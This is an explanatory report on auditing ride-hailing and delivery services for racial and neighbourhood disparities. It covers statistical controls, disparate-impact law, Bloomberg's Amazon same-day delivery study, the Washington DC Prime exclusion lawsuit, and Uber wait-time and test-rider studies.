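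The gap also disappears if the auditor keeps the same numbers but groups the blocks by how many requests they produced last year, labeling them "busy" and "quiet" instead of "dense" and "sparse." But the quiet blocks may have produced few requests because cars stopped coming, in which case the auditor has used the policy's earlier results to excuse its current ones. This is included-variable bias, which comes from controlling for a variable that doesn't justify the difference and may have helped produce it. The arithmetic is the same for both groupings, so the auditor has to find out how the blocks came to differ.

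*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 case in which the Supreme Court established the disparate-impact doctrine. Duke Power required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black workers and had little to do with the jobs. Comparing Black and White workers with the same education would have hidden much of the harm, because the diploma rule caused it. A test that controlled for the borrower's neighborhood would likewise miss mortgage redlining. In Washington, controlling for ZIP code would mean comparing residents of 20019 only with one another.

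Deciding whether to control for income and crime is similarly difficult. Poorer residents may want fewer rides at current fares, which is a reason to control for income. But if the dispatch policy favors expensive trips, that control removes the effect the auditor is looking for. Recorded crime reflects where the police patrol as well as real danger, and a manager may have used it to draw up an exclusion list.

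Jung and colleagues propose a middle course called risk-adjusted regression. The auditor first uses all available information to estimate how well each decision would serve the decision maker's legitimate aim. The auditor then compares groups while controlling only for that estimate, and checks how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to change the result. Jung and colleagues tried this on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City. Among people with a similar estimated chance of carrying a weapon, officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than White people, and the disparities were substantially larger than in a standard regression with every control.

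For deliveries, the auditor could estimate what each order costs to serve and compare orders of equal cost. Crime would then count only to the extent that it raises the cost. This approach requires a measurable aim. The cost may also reflect past neglect, since a pickup is expensive when the nearest car is far away.

An ordinary regression is even less useful when the auditor has every input to a model that doesn't use race. Coots and colleagues explain that controlling for all the inputs would correctly show that race has no direct effect, even if the model makes systematic errors about one group. They instead compared the profit on about 80,000 loans. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, while loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned 8.3% to 8.8%, which suggests that the platform gave Black borrowers relatively favorable terms. The researchers found that this was partly because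 the platform underestimated Black borrowers' risk.

The best approach is probably to report the gap several times, starting with the raw gap, then adjusting for features the operator can't change, such as rivers and street layout, and only then for disputed ones such as past demand. If the gap disappears only after the last adjustment, readers can see which assumption the operator's defense depends on.

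### Cost and safety as reasons

Operators have a reasonable case for serving some places less. A company that loses money on one route has to recover it elsewhere, and no business can reach every address equally fast. Companies also have a duty to their drivers and may know about threats that outsiders don't. Amazon cited driver safety as its reason for providing less service in parts of Washington.

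A good reason for limiting delivery may not justify the particular limit a company chose. Domino's Pizza faced this problem after a Black resident of Fayetteville, North Carolina, alleged in 1998 that a store had refused to deliver to her because of her race. The Department of Justice's *Agreement Between the United States and Domino's Pizza LLC* closed the investigation in 2000 without deciding whether the company had discriminated. Domino's denied discriminating and said its limits were based entirely on safety.

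Under the new policy, stores could limit delivery only where there was evidence of a current threat to drivers. They had to keep the restricted area narrow and review the decision every year, according to the department's announcement, *Justice Department Reaches Agreement with Domino's Pizza, Inc. on Delivery Services Policy* (2000). Under Domino's *Delivery Area Security Procedure Manual*, which details the policy, investigators may gather police reports, visit during the day and in the evening, and ask other delivery businesses about their experience. They may also collect records of incidents elsewhere in the store's delivery area, which would show whether the restricted streets are really more dangerous than those the store still serves. The manual sets no number of incidents that would justify a limit. It also forbids staff to use the term "red lining" and recommends "limited delivery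 service area" instead.

An auditor could ask Amazon for the same kind of evidence: incident records from the two ZIP codes, records from areas it kept serving, and signs that someone reviewed the exclusion during the nearly four years it lasted. The lawsuit alleged that Amazon used outside carriers such as UPS and the Postal Service for these deliveries (Insurance Journal, 2024). Critics could take that as proof that drivers could work there safely, while Amazon could answer that the threats were aimed at people delivering its packages. Only the incident records could show whether other carriers' drivers faced the same risk.

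Claims about cost need similar checks, starting with whether the company assessed the area alone or as an addition to existing routes. In lending, US courts have partly settled which reasons can justify unequal outcomes. According to Coots and colleagues, the courts accept creditworthiness but have rejected "market forces." Auditors of ride and delivery services have no such list, so they need to write and defend their own.

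### What a legal claim requires

In a disparate-impact claim, showing a gap and justifying it are separate steps. Under the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), the complainant must first show that a policy has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. For public accommodations (businesses open to the public), the company must then show that the policy is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest." If it succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same interest. In South, that alternative might be a small bonus for drivers who take trips there, if it improved service without undermining the company's finances.

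Both sides need empirical evidence, which can include census data and surveys. Anecdotes alone are not enough. The order of the steps is also a good reason to measure a gap before adding disputed controls, because an auditor who adjusts for past demand first accepts the company's justification without testing it.

Federal law provides no clear route for a claim of discriminatory effect against a private ride-hailing or delivery company. Disparate-impact law covers employment and housing, and courts have consistently applied it to credit. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in public accommodations, but the businesses it lists are mainly hotels, restaurants, gas stations and entertainment venues. Domino's was covered as a restaurant business, but ride-hailing and online retail are not listed. It also appears unsettled whether Title II covers unintended effects. The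 Domino's case began with a complaint about discriminatory effect, but the agreement did not resolve that question.

Title VI of the same act applies to organizations that receive federal money, including many public transit agencies. The statute itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. For decades, federal regulations also prohibited practices with discriminatory effects, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals couldn't sue to enforce that prohibition, which left enforcement to the government.

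It has now stopped doing so. In April 2025, President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025) told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review pending cases. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations that December, and the Department of Transportation (2026) did the same on June 11, 2026. The administration argues that such liability pushes businesses into "racial balancing" to avoid lawsuits. The three-step test weakens that objection, since a company with a good justification can keep its policy, but a cautious company might still aim for equal numbers.

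An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the laws on housing and employment remain in force. State law can also go further, and Jung and colleagues name Illinois and California as states with broader disparate-impact laws. New Jersey's rules, which took effect in December 2025, cover unintended effects in public accommodations and require companies to take reasonable steps to ensure that a vendor's systems comply. They don't specify whether a ride-hailing or delivery app is a public accommodation, so a court may have to decide. The executive order directs the US Attorney General to look for grounds to challenge such state laws.

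The Washington lawsuit didn't test any of this, because it relied on the District's Consumer Protection Procedures Act, as the law firm Kelley Drye explained in *DC AG Sues Amazon for Failing to Deliver Prime Membership Benefits*.

Lenders have faced a stricter system because regulators can examine them without waiting for a complaint. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people in and around the industry for *The Fair Lending Model* and found that these examinations were the main reason lenders tested their models for discrimination. The researchers describe this supervision as distinct from other areas of US civil rights law. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate impact from its main credit regulation.

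### A European comparison

European Union law covers unintended ethnic discrimination in services available to the public. A neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to disprove it.

The leading case, the European Court of Justice's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), concerned electricity meters in Dupnitsa, Bulgaria. The power company CHEZ put every meter in a mostly Roma district on pylons at a height of six to seven meters, while it installed meters elsewhere at 1.7 meters. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop in the district, complained that she couldn't check her bills. CHEZ said it had placed the meters that high because of widespread tampering,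 but it withdrew its requests for an expert report and witnesses on the grounds that the tampering was common knowledge.

CHEZ also argued that the court should compare the district only with others that had similar levels of tampering. This is a legal version of the dispute over controls, because such a comparison could have made the gap disappear before the company had to justify it. The court refused, according to EU Law Analysis' *When all people in district are victims* (2015), a post by Nikolova's lawyer, Simon Cox. The court required an objective justification for any disadvantage imposed on a Roma-majority district and not on others. Nikolova didn't have to prove her own ethnicity, because the practice affected everyone in the district.

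The European Court of Justice (2015) said the practice seemed disproportionate even if the tampering was real, but left the final decision to the Bulgarian court. Before that court ruled, CHEZ agreed to lower the meters, according to the Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*.

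## Auditing which neighborhoods are offered the service

Anyone can ask a company whether it serves an address. In 2016, Bloomberg used Amazon's answers to study its free same-day delivery in US cities, comparing the ZIP codes Amazon served with census data on their residents. An auditor could do the same for almost any service with a geographic boundary.

The investigation began with a holiday shopping story in November 2015. The reporter Spencer Soper and the graphics artist David Ingold were working out how many people the new service could reach when they noticed that it skipped Chicago's South Side. Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* describes what they did next. They saw a pattern before deciding what to measure, which is the wrong order for a formal audit. This probably did little harm because they chose a very simple measure, the share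 of each racial group living where Amazon offered the service.

### From a list of ZIP codes to a share with access

Shoppers could enter a ZIP code on Amazon's website to see whether same-day delivery was available there. The page's source code contained every ZIP code with the service, so Bloomberg's team could copy the whole list at once. If a company keeps its list hidden, an auditor can enter the ZIP codes one at a time. A few real orders are also worth placing, since a delivery offered on the website may arrive late.

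The team took data on residents from the American Community Survey, a continuous survey by the Census Bureau. Its five-year estimates cover block groups, which are much smaller than ZIP codes and usually have between 600 and 3,000 residents. The team then used mapping software to calculate how much of each block group lay inside Amazon's delivery area. This step needs care because ZIP codes are sets of mail routes, and their boundaries on a census map are approximate.

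When a boundary cuts through a block group, the auditor has to estimate how many residents live on each side. The simplest assumption is that people are spread evenly, so that a block group with 40% of its area inside the boundary counts as 40% covered. The share of a racial group with access to the service is then

Σ sᵢgᵢ / Σ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the number of people from that group in block group i, and sᵢ is the share of the block group's area that the company serves.

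Knight Lab's account includes the census figures for one Chicago block group. The last column below is based on an illustrative assumption that Amazon served 40% of the block group's area.

| Group | Residents | Margin of error | Counted as covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,315 | 569 | 1,326 |
| White | 1,252 | 317 | 501 |
| Black | 687 | 389 | 275 |
| Asian | 660 | 192 | 264 |
| Hispanic | 583 | 218 | 233 |

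An auditor can't reach a verdict from this block group alone. With a margin of error of 389, the number of Black residents could plausibly be between 298 and 1,076, and the number covered between 119 and 430. Black residents might make up anywhere from a tenth to almost a third of the population. The true numbers could also fall outside these ranges, because the Census Bureau normally sets its margins at 90% confidence.

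The calculation applies the same 40% to every racial group, so it can't show a racial gap within a block group, even with better population figures. A gap appears only when the auditor adds up block groups that differ in both racial makeup and coverage. Suppose a small city consists of the Chicago block group and two invented ones.

| Block group | Area served | White residents | Black residents |
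|---|---|---|---|
| First invented one | 100% | 2,000 | 600 |
| Chicago example | 40% | 1,252 | 687 |
| Second invented one | 0% | 300 | 1,200 |

Of the 3,552 White residents, 2,501 (2,000 + 501) have access, or 70%. Of the 2,487 Black residents, 875 (600 + 275) do, or 35%. Black residents of this city are therefore half as likely as White residents to live where the company offers the service.

The large margin of error in the Chicago block group hardly affects this result. The citywide share of Black residents with access would be 34% if the block group had 298 Black residents and 36% if it had 1,076. The assumption that people are spread evenly matters much more. The citywide share would rise to 52% if all 687 Black residents of the block group lived in the served part, and fall to 24% if none did.

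Both problems are usually smaller across a whole city. A ZIP code boundary crosses only some of the block groups, and for those the auditor can use the ten-year census, which counts people in much smaller blocks. Sampling errors also partly cancel out when block groups are added together. If the errors are independent, 100 block groups with the same figures as the Chicago one would have a total of 68,700 Black residents, with a margin of error of about 3,890. That is 6% of the total, compared with 57% for a single block group.

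The auditor should choose between the city limits and the wider metropolitan area before calculating either result, because the choice can change the measured gap and more data won't settle it. Suppose the small city has a suburb without the service, where 2,000 White and 200 Black people live. Including the suburb lowers the White share with access to 45% and the Black share to 33%. Black residents are then 72% as likely as White residents to have access, instead of half as likely, even though nothing has changed for anyone in the city.

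The overlay would also suit robotaxis, or driverless taxis, because they operate only inside a mapped area. Placing that map beside a map of household income may suggest a pattern, but it doesn't measure how many people in each group have access. A robotaxi audit would also need to check destinations, because both ends of a trip have to be inside the boundary. Someone who lives just inside it may be unable to take a robotaxi to the nearest hospital.

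### What Bloomberg found

MIT Technology Review (2016) reported that Black residents of Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington were "about half as likely" as White residents to live in neighborhoods with same-day delivery. In Atlanta, 96% of White residents had access, so the figure for Black residents must have been near 48%. If it was exactly 48%, then 52% of Black residents lacked the service compared with 4% of White residents, making Black residents 13 times as likely to be without it.

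In Boston, the most striking case, Amazon offered same-day delivery everywhere except the three ZIP codes that make up Roxbury, where about 59% of residents were Black and 15% were White, according to Boston Magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury*. One Roxbury resident, a Prime member for three years, complained that people a 15-minute walk away could get the service.

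Business Insider's *Some Amazon Prime services seem to exclude many predominantly black zip codes* reports that Amazon served every New York borough except the Bronx, but served everyone in Seattle, its home city. More than half of the Bronx's residents are Hispanic, so comparing only Black and White New Yorkers would miss many of the people affected. The census table Bloomberg used counts Hispanic residents separately, so an auditor can calculate their share too.

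Amazon said it had looked at the concentration of Prime members, the distance to its warehouses and whether it could find delivery partners. "Demographics play no role in it. Zero," said Craig Berman, the company's vice president for global communications. GeekWire noted that Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon had used race. Amazon refused to give Soper and Ingold data on where its Prime customers and warehouses were, so they couldn't test its explanation directly.

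The map does allow a partial test. Distance is a weak explanation for Roxbury, because an area with service on every side can't be farther from an outside warehouse than all of its neighbors are. Delivery partners are a more plausible explanation in principle. Amazon couldn't send same-day parcels through the Postal Service, so it relied on its own drivers and local couriers (Fortune, 2016). But those drivers and couriers already worked in the streets around Roxbury, and Amazon would have needed a reason why they couldn't go in. The number of members could explain the gap on its own if Roxbury had few of them, but only Amazon knew that number.

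Bloomberg counted all residents rather than only Prime members, so its figures included people who hadn't joined because the fast service wasn't available.

### Checking a promise to expand

Amazon also argued that it was misleading to examine its coverage so closely while the service was new. Berman said that the service would eventually reach every ZIP code in the same-day cities, but that there was no timetable. *Reflections on Amazon same-day delivery excluding Roxbury* (2018), a blog post, quotes Bloomberg's response and reports that Amazon had announced 12 more same-day cities since Bloomberg first contacted it in February 2016. Over those months, Amazon hadn't added the excluded majority-Black ZIP codes in cities where it already operated.

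After the story appeared, Amazon promised same-day delivery to Roxbury, the South Side and the Bronx. *Amazon same day delivery racial bias pledge* reports that the company then pledged, in a statement the Congressional Black Caucus passed to Bloomberg, to cover every ZIP code in its 27 same-day cities "very shortly" and not to launch in a new region until it had a carrier for every ZIP code there. The speed of the promise suggests that the obstacles were not very large, although Amazon may also have accepted some unprofitable routes to end the bad publicity.

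A promise like this is easy to check if someone keeps a record. Bloomberg's team wrote a script that downloaded Amazon's list several times a day, compared it with the previous version and sent an email when anything changed. The saved lists would show when each ZIP code gained the service and whether Amazon later removed any ZIP codes. An auditor should start this record before contacting the company, because websites normally show only the current list.

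### When the service is available but slow

Checking only whether Amazon Prime was available would have revealed no problem in Washington's ZIP codes 20019 and 20020 in 2023, because Amazon sold memberships and packages arrived there. But in June 2022, the company had stopped sending its own branded trucks to these ZIP codes and given all Prime deliveries there to outside carriers. The D.C. Attorney General's Office alleged that Amazon knew these carriers were often slower. After the change, the share of packages arriving within two days of checkout fell to about a quarter.

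This measure starts at checkout, so it includes any delay already built into the delivery estimate. Amazon's spokesperson, Kelly Nantel, said that customers could always see at checkout when to expect their orders. A package that is quoted at five days and takes five days is on time, so an audit of late deliveries could have given the two ZIP codes a perfect score while their residents waited much longer than everyone else.

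Totals can also mislead. Amazon said that since 2022 it had delivered nearly 1.5 million Prime-eligible products within two days to members in the two ZIP codes, Hadero reported. That figure doesn't show how many products took longer. The lawsuit's figure of more than 4.5 million packages over four years can't serve as the denominator for a two-day delivery rate, because it covers a different period and a package can hold several products.

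An outside auditor could have found the slowdown without Amazon's records. Customers' order histories show when they ordered and when the package came, so volunteers in different neighborhoods could share theirs. At the reported rates, about a quarter of packages would have arrived within two days in the excluded ZIP codes, compared with about three quarters across the District. The auditor could also put the same item in a shopping cart, enter addresses around the city and record the delivery dates the website quotes. That would be quicker but would measure only the delivery times Amazon promised.

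### Comparing before and after

In 20019, the two-day share fell from more than 72% in 2021 to 25% in 2023, a drop of at least 47 percentage points. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the fall came from the exclusion, because deliveries might have slowed everywhere. The standard solution is a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in a comparison area from the change in the affected one. If c is the District-wide share in 2021, the estimated effect in percentage points is

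(25 − 72) − (74 − c) = c − 121

The text of the Attorney General's announcement gives no value for c, but it says the District-wide share had increased to more than 74%, so c must have been lower than the 2023 figure. The estimated effect is a loss of 51 points if c was 70%, and 61 points if it was 60%. Because service improved across the District, the estimated loss must be larger than the simple fall of 47 points, whatever the value of c.

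It would be a mistake to use NBC New York's District-wide figure of 72% as the baseline, because the Attorney General's announcement gives 72% as the 2021 figure for the two ZIP codes. A District-wide average would also presumably include those ZIP codes, which would pull it down after the exclusion. A better comparison is the rest of the city, where the lawsuit put the share at 75%, according to Hadero.

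The method assumes that without the exclusion, deliveries in the two ZIP codes would have changed in line with those elsewhere. Monthly figures would help check this. A sudden drop in the two-day share in June 2022 would point to the exclusion, while a steady decline starting in 2021 would suggest that something else was also slowing deliveries. Annual figures for 2022 would be less useful because they mix months before and after the change. Another check is whether the two-day share rose again after the exclusion ended in April 2026, as it should have once Amazon's own trucks returned.

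Since both sides agree that people at Amazon decided on the change, the comparison is mainly useful for measuring the damage.

### The safety explanation

Some evidence supports Amazon's concern about its drivers' safety. The police districts that cover the two ZIP codes reported more violent crime than the District overall, according to NBC New York, and carjackers took an Amazon van near one of the ZIP codes in 2023. But an armed carjacker also attacked an Amazon driver miles away, in Northwest Washington. Two incidents can't establish which areas were more dangerous, and general crime rates include many crimes unrelated to deliveries.

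The most useful incident records would be those from before June 2022, counted per delivery. Later records are much less informative because Amazon's trucks no longer visit the excluded streets, so its own deliveries can't show whether the danger has passed. To review its decision properly, the company would have to look at other carriers' experience or send some of its own drivers back.

Amazon's 2016 explanation would not have applied here. According to the lawsuit, almost half of the people in the two ZIP codes were Prime members, so there was no shortage of customers. The District also argued that these members were more likely to depend on Amazon because they had fewer shops nearby.

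In 2017, the local news site DCist had already reported that Amazon's restaurant delivery service excluded some Washington neighborhoods, including one of the two ZIP codes. That adds to the evidence of persistently worse service, but it doesn't show that Amazon had the same reason for both exclusions.

### What the settlement changed

Under the October 2026 settlement, Amazon will refund $7.25 million in membership fees and pay the District $1 million in penalties. Affected residents will get back nearly half of what they paid for Prime during the exclusion, according to the Attorney General's statement in Prince Of Petworth. If the refunds go to about 48,000 people, the average refund will be $151, slightly more than the price of a one-year membership.

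The District's claim concerned deception, so the settlement doesn't resolve whether the exclusion was discriminatory. Its safeguards are meant to let customers make an informed decision about Prime if Amazon excludes an area again. A resident notified of an exclusion could cancel the membership, but deliveries to that area would still be slow.

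## Auditing waiting times, cancellations and fares

Amazon's website showed which ZIP codes it served, but ride-hailing companies publish no list of the places where riders wait too long. Outside auditors have used three methods to find these places, each of which measures a different part of a trip. They have queried the app from a grid of points across a city, sent out test riders who differ only in race, and analyzed the trip records that some cities require companies to disclose.

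| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of queries | Quoted waits and surge prices, even where nobody requests a ride | Refusals, cancellations and actual waits |
| Matched test riders | Acceptances, cancellations and actual waits for similar people in the same place | Differences between places, unless the routes cover many of them |
| Public trip records | Times, places and fares of millions of completed trips | Requests that failed, and usually the riders' identities |

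Most of the field data date from 2015 to 2019, and the companies have since replaced their dispatch systems, as Lyft did when it adopted a learned policy. Auditors can still use the methods, but the older numbers don't describe the service riders get today.

### A grid of queries in Washington

Chen, Mislove and Wilson built one of the first grids for *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015). They ran 43 emulated copies of Uber's app and gave each one false GPS coordinates so that the copies together covered a whole city. According to *Observing Algorithmic Marketplaces In-the-Wild* (2017), each copy received data on the eight nearest cars, the surge multiplier and the estimated wait every five seconds.

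Jennifer Stark and Nick Diakopoulos used a similar method in Washington in 2016. Diakopoulos had already found that surge pricing seemed to move existing drivers around instead of bringing more onto the road. He and Stark wanted to know which neighborhoods lost drivers as a result. They published their results in The Washington Post as *Uber seems to offer better service in areas with more white people* (2016).

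Stark began with a grid of 22 by 22 points. She removed those outside the District and those without a street address, such as points in a river, where nobody would request a car. Some small census tracts then had no points, so she added their centers, moving seven by hand to the nearest valid address. This gave her 276 locations. For four weeks from February 3, a script queried Uber for the wait and the surge multiplier at every location every three minutes, the length of the shortest surges in the city. If no query failed, it took these measurements about 3.7 million times.

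The researchers kept only the figures for uberX, Uber's standard service, and averaged them within each tract. They then fitted a regression of this form:

wait = b₁R + b₂I + b₃P + b₄D + b₅(R × I) + b₆(R × P)

R is the share of residents who are people of color, I is median household income, P is the poverty rate and D is population density, all measured in standard deviations from their averages. The coefficient on race, b₁, was 0.48, so at average income and poverty, a tract one standard deviation above average in its share of people of color had a quoted wait 0.48 standard deviations longer than a tract with an average share. The association was stronger in poorer tracts, rising to 0.48 + 0.31 = 0.79 where the poverty rate was one standard deviation above average.

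In OpenNews' *How I Investigated Uber Surge Pricing in D.C.*, Stark recalls that an Uber engineer asked about density when the researchers called the company for comment. She added it to the model while Diakopoulos kept the company on the phone, and the result held. It would have been safer to choose the controls before the call, when nobody had a result to defend.

The average quoted wait was almost seven minutes in tracts such as Congress Heights and Washington Highlands, and just over four in Dupont Circle, Logan Circle and Georgetown. Those last three neighborhoods had surge pricing 43% of the time, which gave drivers a reason to go there. Edgewood was one exception. Three quarters of its residents were people of color, but waits were short, perhaps because of the nearby universities, restaurants and bars.

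The researchers could not tell whether the slower tracts lacked drivers or riders. Uber's system gave them wait times and prices but not how many people opened the app. Low demand could have led to fewer surges and fewer drivers, or long waits could have driven riders away and produced censored demand. Some drivers wrote in online forums that they went offline to avoid requests from particular areas. Uber replied that "city dynamics are complicated" and that more research was needed.

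A short quoted wait is also of little use to someone who can't pay through the app. Stark cites a 2013 estimate that 14.5% of Washington residents had no bank account. CNT's *Is Ridehailing Equitably Available Across Chicago?* likewise distinguishes the availability of a service from access to it.

### A bug in the collection script

Stark and Diakopoulos put their code online, and a reader found a bug in the script that collected the data. They fixed the bug in October 2016, collected a new dataset and published the changes in *Correction to "Uber seems to offer better service"*.

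| Result | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Race coefficient for quoted wait | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Race coefficient for time in surge | −0.57 | −0.62 |
| Average wait in Congress Heights and similar tracts | Almost 7 min | Over 6.5 min |
| Average wait in Dupont Circle, Logan Circle and Georgetown | Just over 4 min | Just over 3 min |
| Range of time in surge across tracts | 16–47% | 2–32% |

The main finding held in the new data and became slightly stronger, but the surge figures changed much more. Even the tract with the least surge pricing had it about a sixth of the time in the original data, but hardly ever in the new data.

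Stark and Diakopoulos concluded that the bug had added noise to the data but not created the association with race. That seems likely, but the table doesn't isolate the bug's effect. The new data came from a different period, when demand and Uber's software may have been different. The researchers also switched from a generalized linear model to a robust regression, which gives unusual tracts less influence. Fitting both models to both datasets would have shown how much of the difference in results came from the change of model.

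Publishing the code exposed the error. Rerunning the same analysis on the same data, which Stark calls reproducing a result, would only have repeated the error. Someone had to read the script, and then the researchers had to collect the data again. Other auditors may not be able to invite that kind of scrutiny. Chen and colleagues, for example, could not publish their data because of Uber's terms of service. An auditor who expects the same restriction should at least plan a second round of collection from the start, preferably with a script written by someone else.

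### Why Seattle looked different

Hughes and MacKenzie (2016), in *Transportation network company wait times in Greater Seattle*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They also used the waits that Uber quoted for its standard service. According to the University of Washington, they collected nearly a million of them over two months in the summer of 2015. After they adjusted for the density of residents and jobs, each extra $10,000 in a neighborhood's average income went with a 2.3% longer wait. Areas with more minority residents had longer waits at some times of day and shorter waits at others, with an average effect close to zero.

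The income effect was small. A neighborhood $50,000 richer than another would have a wait about 12% longer, or 36 seconds more on a five-minute wait. The effect is also hard to compare with Washington's, because the Washington model included both income and poverty. Waits there were shorter in tracts with higher incomes, holding poverty constant, and also in tracts with more poverty, holding income constant.

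The disagreement about race matters more, and the bug doesn't explain it, since the race coefficient in Washington rose after the correction. A more plausible explanation is that Stark and Diakopoulos adjusted for how many people live in a tract but not for how many work there. An office district can have few residents and still attract a lot of cars. If Washington's mostly White tracts are closer to offices, shops and bars, the race coefficient will include some of that advantage. The Washington data are public, so anyone can add a jobs variable to the regression and see how much of the 0.53 remains. The auditor would still have to decide whether a tract's distance from jobs justifies a longer wait.

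Most people of color in Washington are Black, while Seattle's largest minority group is Asian. If waits were longer in Black neighborhoods and shorter in Asian ones, a measure that combined the two groups could come out near zero. Averaging over the day could also hide a gap. A neighborhood with slow service during the morning commute and fast service at night may have an ordinary average wait.

Geography may also explain why the cities' results differ. In Washington, waits were shortest in the center and longest at the edges, where Congress Heights and Washington Highlands lie. The same dispatch policy could produce a racial gap there and none in a city where minority residents live closer to downtown. Geography and the missing control for jobs are together the most plausible explanation, but nobody seems to have run both cities' data through the same model. The Washington coefficient is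 also less certain than it looks, because neighboring tracts are not independent observations.

### Quoted waits and actual waits

Both grids measured what Uber quoted to potential riders. *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies* (Ge, Knittel and colleagues, 2016) provides a way to check such quotes. Its test riders in Seattle recorded the quoted wait just before each request, then timed the car from acceptance to arrival.

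| Service | Average quoted wait | Average actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| UberX | 4.1 min | 4.6 min |
| Lyft | 3.0 min | 4.7 min |
| Flywheel, a taxi app | 6.2 min | 7.4 min |

Judged by its quotes, Lyft was more than a minute faster than Uber. Judged by when the car came, the two were about equal.

Errors like these don't affect a comparison between neighborhoods if they are the same everywhere. But a quote is given before any driver has seen the request, so it can't include the delay when a driver cancels and another has to come from farther away. On UberX, Black test riders were quoted an average of 4.3 minutes and White ones 3.9, a difference that was not statistically significant, but they actually waited 5.3 and 4.0 minutes. A grid of queries would have missed most of that gap, and would also miss a gap between neighborhoods if drivers cancel more often in some of them.

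Uber's former chief executive admitted that the waits its system gave to outside software were "different than actual (i.e. wrong)," according to Nock, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Equity Effects of Rare Events on Transportation Network Company and Transit Riders*. Researchers with ride-hailing order records can avoid this problem. *HCRide* used more than a million orders from Shenzhen, China, to map actual waits in 491 regions. Waits differed significantly between the business district and the suburbs, and they also varied a lot within a single region over the day. An auditor who samples only in the evening could therefore get a different map from one who samples at noon.

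### Sending matched test riders

In a matched test, people who differ in race request the same trips under the same conditions. Ge and colleagues hired eight students in Seattle: two Black men, two Black women, two White men and two White women. For six weeks in 2015, the students followed seven fixed tours of the city after the evening rush hour. They carried identical phones and took screenshots when they requested a trip, when a driver accepted, when the car arrived and when it dropped them off.

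Drivers on both UberX and Lyft took 16% to 28% longer to accept Black riders' requests. Black riders also waited 29% to 35% longer for an UberX to arrive, but their waits for a Lyft did not differ significantly. At the time, Lyft drivers saw a rider's name and photo before accepting, while Uber drivers saw the name only afterward. A Lyft driver who wanted to avoid Black riders could ignore the request, but an Uber driver had to accept it and then cancel, which delayed the rider more.

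With only eight people, the researchers could not fully separate the effects of race from those of personal habits. One student may have taken screenshots more slowly than another. One of the Black men also left partway through, and White men made more of the trips on the downtown tour, where cars were probably easier to find.

The Boston experiment solved the first problem by giving each student rider two accounts, one with a Black-sounding name and one with a White-sounding name. The researchers chose students whose appearance would fit either name. Between November 2015 and March 2016, the students made 911 requests. UberX drivers canceled 10.1% of requests under the Black-sounding names and 4.9% under the White-sounding ones. If the students used both sets of names equally often, those rates represent about 23 and 11 cancellations, which are small counts for such a widely cited result.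 For men in sparsely populated areas, a Black-sounding name raised the cancellation rate by 15.7 percentage points.

Lyft's cancellation rates showed no such difference, but this doesn't show that its drivers treated riders equally, because riders couldn't record when a driver ignored their request. Some drivers also accepted a trip and then stayed where they were or drove away from the rider. Under the researchers' rules, the student canceled after 20 minutes and logged it as a cancellation by the driver. An audit that relied on the app's own labels would have counted these as cancellations by the rider.

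Waits in Boston were about the same under both sets of names. Ge and colleagues suggest this was because Boston had more drivers close together. However, they excluded 46 trips with an earlier cancellation from their analysis of waits, so the comparison may miss some of the delay that cancellations cause. The experiment ended early because banks and the companies flagged the payments as possible fraud, and Uber closed some of the accounts. Anyone planning a similar audit should expect these problems.

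*Using Information to Curb Racial Discrimination* (Knittel, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports a later randomized trial in Uber's app that tested two changes to what drivers see. Under the standard design, drivers canceled more often the more likely a name was to belong to a Black rider. Showing the rider's star rating in larger type eliminated the difference, while showing the name earlier had little effect. The trial confirms that drivers' choices caused part of the problem and that Uber could influence those choices through screen design.

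### Los Angeles and the comparison with taxis

The largest of these tests took place in Los Angeles over nine weeks in late 2017. For *Ridehail Revolution*, Brown (2018) had 18 students request more than 1,700 Uber, Lyft and taxi rides from two places along a light rail line. She gives the main figures in *The Equalizer*, in Transfers Magazine. Black riders waited 52 seconds longer than White riders for an Uber, 64 seconds longer for a Lyft and ten and a half minutes longer for a taxi. Their cancellation rate was also higher, by four percentage points on the apps and 11 points with taxis.

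Taxi service was also much worse for everyone. The average wait was 24.3 minutes for a taxi and 5.6 minutes for an Uber or Lyft. Nearly 20% of taxi requests never produced a ride, compared with four out of 1,271 requests (about 0.3%) on the apps.

Ge and colleagues had found a similar contrast in Seattle. When students hailed taxis downtown, the first empty taxi stopped nearly 60% of the time for White students and less than 20% of the time for Black students. The students made only 36 attempts, but the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

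So the apps seem to have substantially reduced discrimination against individual riders, and a city that restricted them could make things worse for the people it meant to protect. But these tests provide little evidence about service redlining. Matching holds the place constant to isolate the effect of race, so a neighborhood where everyone waits 15 minutes would pass. Brown's two sites were both central and on a rail line. The Seattle tours did cover a range of neighborhoods, and drivers on UberX and Lyft were no slower to accept requests from the areas with the most Black residents. That fits what Hughes and MacKenzie found in the same city.

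### How quick rematching limits the damage

Drivers can cancel on Black riders twice as often and still add little to their average wait if those riders find another car quickly. Suppose there are five extra cancellations for every 100 requests, and each one delays the rider by two minutes. That adds ten minutes across 100 riders, or an average of six seconds each. If finding another car took 20 minutes, the average would rise by a full minute. In both cases, the whole delay falls on five riders, which can't be seen from the average alone.

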